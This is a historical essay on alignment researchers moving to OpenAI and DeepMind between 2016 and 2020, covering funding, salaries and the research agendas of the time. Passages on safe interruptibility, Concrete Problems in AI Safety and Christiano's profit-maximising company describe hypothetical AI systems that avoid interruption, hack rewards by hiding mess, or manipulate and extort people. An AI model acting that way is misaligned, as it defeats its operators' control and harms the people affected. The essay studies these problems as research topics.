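# Why alignment researchers joined OpenAI and DeepMind from 2016 to 2020, and what followed

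## Who worked on AI alignment before 2016

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers or users intend. In 2015 the main employers of full-time alignment researchers were two small institutions: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. Between 2016 and 2020 many of the field's best-known researchers took jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind, which were trying to build the most capable AI systems in the world. Few started their own organizations in those years. From late 2020 a number of them left, and some founded new companies and nonprofits.

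A frontier lab is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Its safety team is the group assigned to alignment or related research. Most people at such a lab do capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more.

Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who also funded early alignment work, compared advanced AI to a rocket, which engineers first try to accelerate as much as possible but soon also need to steer. Kumar (2015) quoted the comparison in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, at a time when very little money went to alignment work. In the summer of 2015, the physicist Max Tegmark told an interviewer that all the investment so far had gone into making systems more intelligent (Carrier Management, 2015).

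The two kinds of research overlap in practice. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 survey of the field by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), listed research topics that the grantmaker's advisers Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt favored. They wanted systems that learn people's values from data, detect when their own predictions are unreliable, make decisions people can understand, and keep working when conditions change. A company selling AI products has commercial reasons to want most of these properties.

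### Why some people thought the problem urgent

Interest grew after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bostrom argued that AI might pass quickly from human-level ability to something far beyond it. He also argued that a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, so high intelligence would not guarantee good aims. Most goals would give such a system reasons to gather resources and resist interference, because both would help it succeed. In one deliberately simple example, an AI whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, converts the Solar System into computing hardware. Open Philanthropy stressed that the AI in such a story understands its makers and pursues exactly the goal they gave it, but they specified that goal badly.

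Nobody knew how soon this might matter. In a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, many AI researchers saw a substantial probability that machines would be able to do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years, and many put the chance within ten years at 10%. Open Philanthropy had not vetted these estimates and gave reasons to doubt them. It noted that chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone, and that useful AI tools that do not pursue goals of their own might arrive first and change the situation.

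There was also a practical objection that early work might be wasted. If the danger was decades away, later researchers would understand the systems better and would do the work that mattered. Open Philanthropy answered that some risks could come sooner and that a mature research community takes years to build. It thought the stakes were high enough to justify preparing.

### MIRI, FHI and the 2015 grants

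MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By 2015 its main program was agent foundations, mathematical research on idealized reasoning and decision-making. One strand dealt with logical uncertainty, the question of what probability a reasoner should give to the result of a calculation it has not carried out. If a program cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to no more than 1. A reasoner that has seen enough digits of π should also expect 8s and 3s equally often, even without a proof. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) describes one algorithm for each requirement and adds that the two approaches seemed incompatible. On corrigibility, the problem of designing a system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off, MIRI reported only small results.

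MIRI's research team grew from three people to six during 2015. MIRI raised $1,584,109 that year, 28% more than the year before, but its donor base was unsteady. Peter Thiel, a key early funder, stopped giving, and one anonymous donation supplied $219,000. MIRI paid researchers based elsewhere to work on its problems and published with outsiders such as Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who both later worked on safety teams at AI labs. In August 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that it would divide its time between agent foundations and a new machine learning agenda led by Jessica Taylor.

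At Oxford, AI safety research grew out of a broader program. Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and for some years its staff wrote mainly about the ethics of human enhancement. The AI chapter of a planned book on existential risk then outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. FHI's total budget in 2013 was about £700,000 (roughly $1 million).

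In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalled that in the early years staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. Amlin, a reinsurance company, supplied about a fifth of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 for a project on risk models that Sandberg considered a poor fit. He wrote as an insider and calls his history neither unbiased nor complete.

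The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group in Boston with Tegmark as its president, was an important source of grants. In January 2015 it published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". DeepMind's founders signed it, as did research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for a grant program, most of it meant for technical research, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015). Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of about $100 million. FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million over up to three years. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

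Applicants asked for about fourteen times what FLI awarded, although many of them worked in law, economics or ordinary computer science and might never have made alignment a career. Much of the money went to projects at existing institutions, including Berkeley, Oxford, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. MIRI got $250,000 over three years for agent foundations. FLI also invited proposals for new centers and funded one in Oxford and Cambridge, but that center's subject was AI policy.

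### DeepMind and OpenAI

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. Google bought the company in 2014. Legg had worried about the dangers of AGI from early on. According to a 2023 TIME profile, in 2011 he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%, and he raised the timing and risks in job interviews to see how applicants reacted. He later led DeepMind's technical safety team for AGI. Legg also thought that abstract safety work would lack a firm basis until researchers had a concrete idea of how an AGI system would function, which gave anyone who agreed a reason to work where people were trying to build one.

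DeepMind already had links with the nonprofits and institutes. Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in 2011. In June 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong, who remained at FHI in Oxford, presented a method for what they called safe interruptibility. A system that learns from rewards may also learn from being stopped, and start avoiding or manipulating the interruptions. Armstrong and Orseau formally defined what it means for a system not to do this. They showed that some kinds of learning system already meet the definition and that others need only small changes, as the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) explained.

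OpenAI began partly as a response to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn largely from court filings. In November Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

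OpenAI (2015) announced itself on December 11 as a nonprofit research company that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text that day, which included a pledge to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely"; the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". The founding team was made up of machine learning scientists and engineers, with Ilya Sutskever as research director, and OpenAI named no safety team. Its funders had committed $1 billion, a figure Elon Musk had proposed so that the lab would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. As a nonprofit, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). OpenAI later said it had to change its structure to attract enough capital.

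### The choices open to a researcher in 2016

An alignment researcher looking for work in 2016 could join a lab, join a university or an existing nonprofit, or found something new.

The labs paid best. OpenAI's first offer letters set a salary of $175,000. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI raised every founding salary by $100,000. One member of the founding team had an offer from DeepMind worth $250,000 a year in total. Elsewhere in the industry, AI specialists with little or no experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 in salary and stock (Metz, 2018, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*), and universities could not compete. These figures describe machine learning researchers in general, so offers to alignment specialists may have differed. But the gap with the nonprofits was wide. If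 MIRI had spent everything it raised in 2015 on the six researchers it had at the end of the year, each would have received about $264,000, less than OpenAI's founding salary of $275,000.

The difference in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, was larger still. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. The discount alone was about thirty times MIRI's income for 2015. Researchers proving theorems in agent foundations had little use for so much compute, but anyone who wanted to test ideas on large neural networks could hardly do so on a nonprofit's budget.

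At OpenAI, which employed 52 people in 2016, a newcomer would work with some of the strongest machine learning researchers of the day, though most of them worked on capabilities. MIRI had few researchers, but all of them worked on alignment. A university could offer senior computer scientists and a supply of students. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, taught at Berkeley, where the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in 2016.

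Researchers' freedom is harder to compare. Academics could choose their questions as long as a funder would pay for the work, but they had to follow university rules. FHI's staff later counted 308 emails to get one small grant paid into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. OpenAI promised openness, but Sutskever told his colleagues in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Recruits saw only the public promise. DeepMind's researchers worked for a subsidiary of Google.

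Someone who founded a new organization would have had the most control over the research but no salary until donors agreed to fund one. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a follow-up to the previous year's survey, called the field highly neglected and said it could productively absorb much more work. By 2017 Dewey, one of FHI's first technical safety hires, was running Open Philanthropy's AI risk program. Money for new organizations was therefore becoming easier to find in the same years that the labs began hiring, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the hiring.

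### Two causal claims and how to count

People have since claimed that the labs slowed the founding of independent organizations between 2016 and 2020 by hiring alignment researchers, and that departures from the labs later led to the founding of the organizations of the 2020s. Both claims depend on what would have happened if the researchers had chosen differently.

The first claim holds only if some of the people who joined labs were willing and able to found an organization instead. The years before 2016 provide a rough baseline, which is low. Apart from OpenAI, the launches that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* highlights for 2013 to 2015 include CSER, FLI, the forecasting project AI Impacts, the Foundational Research Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. None of these existed chiefly to do technical alignment research. If hardly anyone founded such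 an organization before the labs were hiring for safety, a shortage afterwards is weak evidence that the hiring caused it. The second claim holds only if something founders gained at OpenAI or DeepMind, such as skills, contacts or a reputation with funders, made their new organizations possible or changed what those organizations did. A list of founders who once worked at either lab is not enough to show this.

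A move into a lab means joining a frontier lab from outside, as paid staff, to do alignment research. This excludes advisers, interns, outside co-authors such as Armstrong, and employees who switched to safety from other work in the same lab. Moves by people who had already worked on alignment are most relevant to the first claim, because those people were the most likely founders.

An independent founding is the creation of an organization, outside any frontier lab, that pays at least one person to work mainly on technical alignment research. Its date is the year that paid work began, which can be later than the year of incorporation. Nonprofits and companies both qualify, while university groups are counted separately. Organizations that only make grants, forecast or study policy don't count. Neither does Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, because it is a frontier lab.

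## The first moves into the labs, 2016 and early 2017

Between August 2016 and January 2017 five people joined OpenAI or DeepMind from outside to work at least partly on alignment.

| Researcher | Came from | Joined | When | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI | August 2016 | Speech recognition; co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| Victoria Krakovna | Harvard (PhD); co-founder of FLI | DeepMind | Late 2016 | Statistics and machine learning; organizing FLI events |
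| Jan Leike | FHI | DeepMind | Late 2016 | Theory of learning systems, partly with MIRI researchers |
| Pedro Ortega | Academic research | DeepMind | Late 2016 | Theory of decision-making |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley (PhD student), then an OpenAI internship | OpenAI | January 2017 | Theoretical computer science; extensive writing on alignment |

Business Insider reported the three DeepMind hires together but could not establish when the lab had formed the safety group they were joining. Krakovna had a PhD in statistics from Harvard and had worked as an engineer at Google. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran on volunteers, so she did not give up a salaried alignment job to join DeepMind. In FLI's short profile *Victoria Krakovna*, she recalled that organizing the institute's events had introduced her to AI researchers and helped turn her thesis toward machine learning.

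Leike did leave an alignment job to join DeepMind. He had written his PhD under Marcus Hutter, who studies the theory of general-purpose learning systems, and then held a brief research post at FHI, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He joined FHI in 2016 and moved to DeepMind the same year, but stayed on at FHI as a research associate. Ortega had a PhD in machine learning from Cambridge and used ideas from information theory and statistical physics to study how systems make decisions.

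Amodei was only partly an alignment hire at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Team update August* introduced him first as a lead author of a speech recognition system and then as a co-author of a safety paper. He later led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to his website, *Dario Amodei*. He came from Google Brain, another of Google's AI research groups, so his move did not take a researcher from the nonprofits or universities.

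Christiano began at OpenAI as an intern. In *Team update*, a 2016 staff announcement, co-founder Greg Brockman welcomed him as a Berkeley PhD student who had written extensively about AI safety. Christiano had also won two awards at a leading conference on theoretical computer science. OpenAI's January 2017 *Team update* listed him among the former interns who had become full-time staff, when the team numbered 45. According to the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit arm, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

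Geoffrey Irving probably joined OpenAI in the same period, but his starting date is uncertain. Like Amodei, he came from another industrial lab. He helped lead a project at Google Brain on proving theorems with neural networks, then led OpenAI's Reflection Team, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a biography published by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), he described working on safety methods at OpenAI with Christiano and Amodei, beginning with thought experiments and small mathematical models.

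### FHI's work with DeepMind

DeepMind was in regular contact with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) before it hired one of them. In 2016 the two groups held weekly meetings and monthly seminars on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London, according to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*. At one seminar, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented his work on models of agents. Owain Evans of FHI then led a discussion of a paper from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley about machines that cooperate with a person to achieve that person's goals.

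Leike also had a direct connection, having written a paper that year with Orseau, Hutter and Tor Lattimore on a learning method called Thompson sampling. He won a best student paper award for it at the conference where Orseau and Stuart Armstrong presented their work on safe interruptibility.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examined which methods of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, leave a system with no reason to prevent or seek interruptions. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in this respect. Both estimate how good an action is by adding the immediate reward to the value of what comes next. For that second value, Q-learning uses the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the action the system actually takes.

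Suppose operators often stop a robot in one corridor. A robot using Sarsa includes the forced stops in its estimate of the corridor's value, so it may learn to stay away. A robot using Q-learning estimates the value as if it will be free to act well there, so the stops do not lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They extended the result to an ideal learner too powerful for any real computer to run, as long as its environment is computable and deterministic.

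The result covers only what a system learns from being interrupted, which is a narrow part of the control problem. A system that already understands its off switch could still have other reasons to resist. But the paper connected corrigibility, which MIRI had studied in the abstract, to algorithms that DeepMind's engineers used. Armstrong was both an FHI fellow and a MIRI research associate, as MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) noted. Hassabis and Legg both pinned tweets about the work.

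Meetings in 2016 also brought together people from nonprofits, universities and industry. In May, ten members of MIRI flew to Oxford for a week-long workshop on controlling AI. MIRI and FHI then ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, which drew more than fifty people from 25 institutions. Leike and Christiano both spoke there, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI September 2016 Newsletter* (2016). Both were working full-time at labs within about half a year.

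### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which described alignment in terms machine learning researchers already used. The paper was about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behavior resulting from poor design. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. None listed MIRI, FHI or DeepMind as an employer.

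They set out five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Avoiding reward hacking: the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision or covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out candy wrappers but keep a stray cellphone, and it cannot ask people about every object it finds.
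- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in an office, and some of its habits are dangerous on a factory floor.

The list is organized by where a design can go wrong. Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designers specify the wrong objective, and better training only makes the system pursue it more effectively. Scalable oversight is a problem when the designers can recognize good behavior but checking it often is impractical. In the last two cases, the objective is right, but problems arise from what the system does while learning or from training data that did not prepare it for its surroundings.

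Part of this was already familiar from Bostrom. His machine uses up the Solar System and the cleaning robot breaks the vase because neither one's objective penalizes the damage. Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures could be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. A researcher could therefore work on side effects without first forming an opinion about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues expected the problems to become more serious as systems grew more capable and acted with less supervision.

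A machine learning team could also test ideas from the discussion of side effects. An obvious first attempt is to penalize a robot for any difference between the room's current and starting states, but the robot would then try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That fails when doing nothing is dangerous, for instance when the robot is holding a heavy box. The designers could instead compare the robot's behavior with a method they know to be safe but inefficient, and let it improve from there. The result would still depend heavily on how they measure change, since a spinning fan could count either as a constant part of the room or as something that is always changing.

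Another proposal was to penalize the robot for gaining influence over its surroundings. Researchers already had a measure called empowerment, which captures how much information an agent's possible actions carry about what happens next. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that it would miss some obvious dangers. A button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can either press it or not. The score would also rise a great deal if a bystander wrote down everything the robot did, even if the effect on the world were trivial.

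A team could program each of these proposals, see how it failed and revise it, although none of them solved the problem and the researchers presented many as preliminary. The paper suggested experiments for all five problems and reviewed existing work on robustness and safe exploration. A newcomer from machine learning had much less to experiment on in agent foundations.

The approach was limited because it kept attention on faults in a system's design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the five problems with real cases to find aspects that existing frameworks handled poorly. But in 2016 the format suited people who wanted to start experiments inside a lab. By January 2017 Amodei and Christiano had joined Schulman at OpenAI, which then employed half of the original paper's six authors.

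### How large the moves were

In February 2017 Sebastian Farquhar estimated the field's size in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a guest post for AI Impacts. He counted the budgets of organizations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, including those that studied strategy or did outreach. By his estimate, they spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and FHI. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. By then, more than 50 organizations had some kind of AI safety program. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but called the figure a very loose guess.

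There were still very few full-time technical researchers. MIRI had the largest group, with seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and a budget of $1.75 million. DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three to four full-time researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. For OpenAI and Google Brain, Farquhar gave a range of 0.5 to 1.5. It is unclear whether he meant each lab or both together, but an OpenAI figure of 1.5 would fit Christiano working on safety full-time and Amodei half-time.

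On either reading, the three labs employed between a third and a half of the full-time technical researchers at these four organizations. Their share of the whole field was smaller, because this count excludes FHI's technical staff and the academics working on FLI grants. But two years earlier, Farquhar had found that almost all AI safety work was done at FHI and MIRI. The field had so few researchers that a handful of hires changed where much of the work was done.

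Farquhar also noted that "several key researchers" had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from nonprofits and academic groups, naming MIRI, FLI and FHI. The known moves match his account better for FHI and FLI than for MIRI. Leike had worked at FHI, and Krakovna had helped found FLI. None of the five left a research post at MIRI, although Leike and Christiano had both written papers with its researchers. MIRI was still recruiting. Ryan Carey joined its machine learning team in September 2016, and Abram Demski accepted a fellowship. FHI grew by a third that year, to about 24 people including support staff and associates.

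The spending figures may overstate the labs' contribution. Farquhar assumed that each industry researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. He estimated that if a lightly funded nonprofit researcher moved to OpenAI, the recorded cost of that person's work would rise about tenfold, even if the work stayed the same. He acknowledged that the same person might also be ten times as valuable at DeepMind. The tenfold gap cannot apply to MIRI as a whole, because its budget came to $250,000 per research fellow, including support staff and other costs.

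Farquhar's estimates have other weaknesses. He had no confirmed headcount from DeepMind and relied on anecdotes about its hiring. He estimated how much time industry researchers spent on safety by talking to some of them and to people outside the labs. He counted only projects that described themselves as AI safety work or that people in the field had pointed out to him, so he left out similar research that computer scientists did for other reasons. He also assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their money in 2016, so part of the growth in 2016 depends on a guess about how quickly universities spent their grants. These weaknesses don't inflate the headcount much, but the year-to-year growth rates deserve little weight.

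Even after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, MIRI's program was still the largest coherent research project Farquhar could find. He wanted more senior machine learning researchers to work on the newer problems, and he urged the field to help the new university centers recruit. He knew of no public commitment by the labs to expand their safety teams.

He also wrote that MIRI was still the only nonprofit doing technical research. The lab hires can explain little of this, because Amodei had come from Google and the DeepMind group had arrived only at the end of 2016. Whatever had kept people from founding technical nonprofits predated the labs' recruiting.

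## The reasons researchers gave for choosing a lab

Most of what the early recruits said publicly about their choice comes from interviews with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that was encouraging people to take jobs like theirs. Amodei gave an interview in July 2017, Leike in March 2018, Christiano in October 2018, and the engineers Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler that November. The interviews also served as recruitment, so the speakers had little reason to dwell on the drawbacks. Amodei and Leike both said their teams were hiring, and 80,000 Hours offered to coach listeners who wanted to work at places like OpenAI.

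All five were explaining decisions they had already made. But Christiano had published part of his reasoning in November 2016, about two months before OpenAI listed him as full-time staff.

### Prosaic AI alignment

Christiano considered the possibility that people would build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, by running known methods, such as reinforcement learning, with far more computing power. He called the result prosaic AGI, and the work of making it do what people want prosaic AI alignment. He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. Learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had already done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required programmers to understand how to think.

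Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, and nobody knew how to write one that captured what people want. Christiano gave the example of an automated company that learns to maximize its profit. It might sell cheaper widgets, but it might also manipulate governments or extort its rivals. Its shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its hardware and its reward, and the law could restrain it while it was weak. If such companies became much more powerful than their owners and the police, neither the shareholders' control nor the law would hold them back.

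Developers could respond by keeping their systems weak enough to control. But any developer who ignored this limit would gain an economic advantage, and a few who did so might quickly overtake everyone else. Christiano thought people would probably cope with this problem, but he saw a significant risk of disaster.

He then argued that waiting would not help much. A programmer in 2016 could already write code that might produce superhuman behavior, given enough computing power and adjustment, but nobody could write the equivalent code for alignment because the existing proposals were still research projects. Building prosaic AGI would fill in design details but, by definition, would not supply the missing ideas. Researchers could therefore start on the problem almost as easily in 2016 as after the system was built.

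Some of the missing details might still matter, but Christiano put a limit on how much. If the right approach depends on which design developers end up using, knowing the design in advance speeds up the work by at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. If that probability is one in four, researchers who work on the design now will have chosen correctly a quarter of the time, so they lose at most a factor of four by not waiting. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, and he thought an early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic.

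Amodei and Leike also expected machine learning to matter. Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that statistical systems had beaten those built purely on hand-written rules, because sights and sounds are too fuzzy for rules to capture. He thought future systems might reason logically, but with neural networks underneath. Leike was more cautious. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said nobody knew whether deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with large neural networks, would lead to AGI, but he thought safety researchers should plan for the possibility.

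### The disagreement with MIRI

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed people first had to understand intelligence much more deeply, and that building AGI before then would put humanity in serious trouble. In MIRI's machine learning agenda, Taylor (2016) wanted methods that would still work on systems much more capable than any that existed, and considered a method unsatisfactory if it depended on the system never discovering some fact or thinking of some strategy. An off switch that works only because the robot doesn't know about it would fail this test.

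Christiano replied that claims of impossibility are hard to establish, because they have to cover every solution anyone might think of. He argued that if prosaic alignment was impossible, people needed to know early, because they could not hope to catch up after building AGI and would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. AI researchers would probably want strong evidence before taking such an agreement seriously, and failed attempts at alignment could help provide it.

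Christiano hoped to use AI systems to help people train slightly more capable ones. In April 2017, in the comments on Ben Hoffman's blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), he gave his overall approach roughly an even chance of working, and understood MIRI's answer to whether it would work as "obviously not". He wanted the field to try easy approaches extensively before committing to a very hard one. Another commenter said that Nate Soares, MIRI's director, disagreed about which approach was easy. This commenter thought that most game theorists would find MIRI's framework of goals and rewards less strange than Christiano's approach.

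The two sides also read the evidence from evolution differently. Christiano wrote that reinforcement learning could more or less certainly produce human-level goal-directed behavior if it used as much computation as evolution had. Jessica Taylor asked how anyone knew this when such methods had not yet mastered all the Atari games. MIRI researchers also cited evolution as a warning that a smarter AI would be hard to align. Christiano told Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, that he didn't find the comparison so discouraging, because people could probably breed animals a little smarter than humans that were also friendly and docile.

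Christiano wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, whereas MIRI, by his account, had the less ambitious aim of building one narrow aligned system without destroying the world. He wanted people to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans had been, but he did not need a guarantee that every future intelligence would be aligned. He also thought the field's failure to solve many safety problems was weak evidence about how hard they were. Amodei was even more optimistic. He thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it approached. He still considered safety research sensible, comparing it to installing a fire alarm even though the smoke is usually harmless.

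Nobody could settle these questions with the systems of 2016. A researcher who agreed with MIRI had little reason to join a lab. One who agreed with Christiano needed to work on machine learning, but could do that at a university or a well-funded nonprofit.

### Experiments, engineers and mentors

Leike had trained as a theorist. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that he had gone to FHI because he expected to keep doing theory. He then decided that empirical research was more valuable, which made DeepMind the better place for him. Few people were doing empirical work on AI safety, and he found it easier to make progress with experiments.

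Leike explained the change more fully to the Future of Life Institute in 2019, about three years after his move. When he became interested in AGI in 2012, nobody knew what kind of system might lead to it, so he chose to study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI weighs the predictions of every computer program that could be producing what it observes, then searches all possible sequences of actions for the best one, which no real machine could do. After a DeepMind system learned to play Atari games from the screen and AlphaGo beat a champion at Go, he concluded that deep reinforcement learning was promising.

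His mathematical training helped little with these systems. Theorists had shown that reinforcement learning settles on good behavior in small problems, where the system keeps a separate entry for every situation. Those guarantees don't hold when a system has to estimate values for situations it has not met, and simple methods can fail even on problems with two states. An experimenter could still take an existing system, change it and see what happened.

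Amodei was suspicious of safety work that experiments could not check, because he thought "it's really easy for people to fool themselves". He had come to the subject through speech recognition. A network trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could transcribe American speakers perfectly but do terribly with British or Indian accents, without any warning that its output was unreliable. He wanted general principles for preventing such failures, and he thought the existing AI safety community discussed AGI too abstractly to provide them.

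He usually advised people to join industrial labs, and he counted OpenAI as one. These labs had more computing power than universities and were winning the competition for talent, though he expected many people to disagree. OpenAI's engineers also built tools that safety researchers could use, such as Universe, which let an AI system play thousands of browser games. Amodei planned to train a system on one racing game, move it to another and study how it misbehaved. Universe worked badly with machine learning methods, and by mid-2017 OpenAI was building a replacement. At DeepMind, according to Leike, research engineers did much of the programming, which left researchers more time to think about concepts.

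Ziegler needed guidance from more experienced researchers. In Wiblin and Harris (2018), *PhD or programming?*, he recalled leaving a machine learning PhD at Stanford after two weeks. He had little background in the subject and no research plan that he thought would make much difference, and a medical scare that proved to be a false alarm added to the stress. He spent about six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI by reading some fifty papers and reproducing a few, and received offers from OpenAI and MIRI. He chose OpenAI because he found its safety team's approach the most promising and could help with research that others had already planned.

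Olsson had more ordinary motives. She found her PhD in computational neuroscience solitary and slow, and wrote to Greg Brockman, whom she knew slightly from MIT, to ask whether OpenAI had any jobs. Machine learning offered prestige and high pay, and some of her friends worried about its long-term effects. She joined as a software engineer, and began to focus her career on the long-term effects of AI only after she arrived and saw how few people were thinking seriously about them. She had moved to Google Brain by the time of the interview.

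These are good reasons to work near machine learning researchers, but they do not all require a frontier lab. Christiano said in October 2018 that people developing alignment methods needed access to machine learning expertise, so they should be somewhere that did reasonably good research, but he didn't think being at the cutting edge was very important. Amodei also recommended Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley as a place to work on safety. He said a teenager could start reproducing published work with a $1,000 graphics processor, although original research at the frontier cost far more.

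### Working where the systems are built

Christiano had a different reason for wanting alignment researchers inside the leading projects. He distinguished between discovering how to build aligned AI and making sure that a project used those discoveries, and he thought where researchers worked mattered a great deal for the second. He believed the only practical way for society's knowledge of alignment to affect how someone built AGI was for people who had made alignment their career to help build it.

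Amodei had made a similar point in 2017. He said OpenAI's general view was that to work on safety "you have to be at the forefront of AI", and that a lab at the forefront is better able to put safety methods into the final system. By 2019 Leike had a technical argument for this. He told the Future of Life Institute that he expected alignment to come from the whole training procedure and the way its components fitted together, rather than from one clever change to an algorithm that a theorist could hand over to the builders. He concluded that researchers had to understand the technology in detail and "be there and have impact while that happens".

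A nonprofit cannot easily match this advantage, however much money it raises. But the argument depends on the lab's managers listening to the safety team, and on researchers choosing the right lab. Christiano said he was very uncertain about how far any developer would go to avoid a catastrophe under pressure. He expected competition to push developers toward the most effective systems, even if those were less reliably beneficial.

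He also didn't think researchers had to choose a lab years in advance. He hoped that as dangerous systems came closer, safety researchers would move to wherever people were building them, and that labs would compete to hire these researchers. On that view, someone could work at a nonprofit for several years and join a lab later. The risk was that someone who arrived late would have no standing there. Armstrong had already taken a middle course by working with DeepMind while at FHI. One of Hoffman's commenters thought alignment researchers needed to be actively collaborating with the leading developers, or at least have open lines of communication with them, when human-level AI became possible.

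OpenAI's safety team was too small in 2017 to have much influence through numbers. Amodei said it consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks, at a lab of about 55 people. Most of his colleagues thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. When he and Christiano published an experiment in which a system learned from people's preferences, some colleagues accepted it as safety research, while others saw it as machine learning with no clear connection to AGI.

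### Influence before "crunch time"

In spring 2021, after leaving OpenAI, Christiano gave his clearest reason for having stayed there. He wrote in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that he had spent a lot of time at OpenAI largely because he wanted to help start a team that applied the best available alignment methods to the most advanced models. Such a team would learn what the work takes in practice and build trust and influence among colleagues, which he called social capital.

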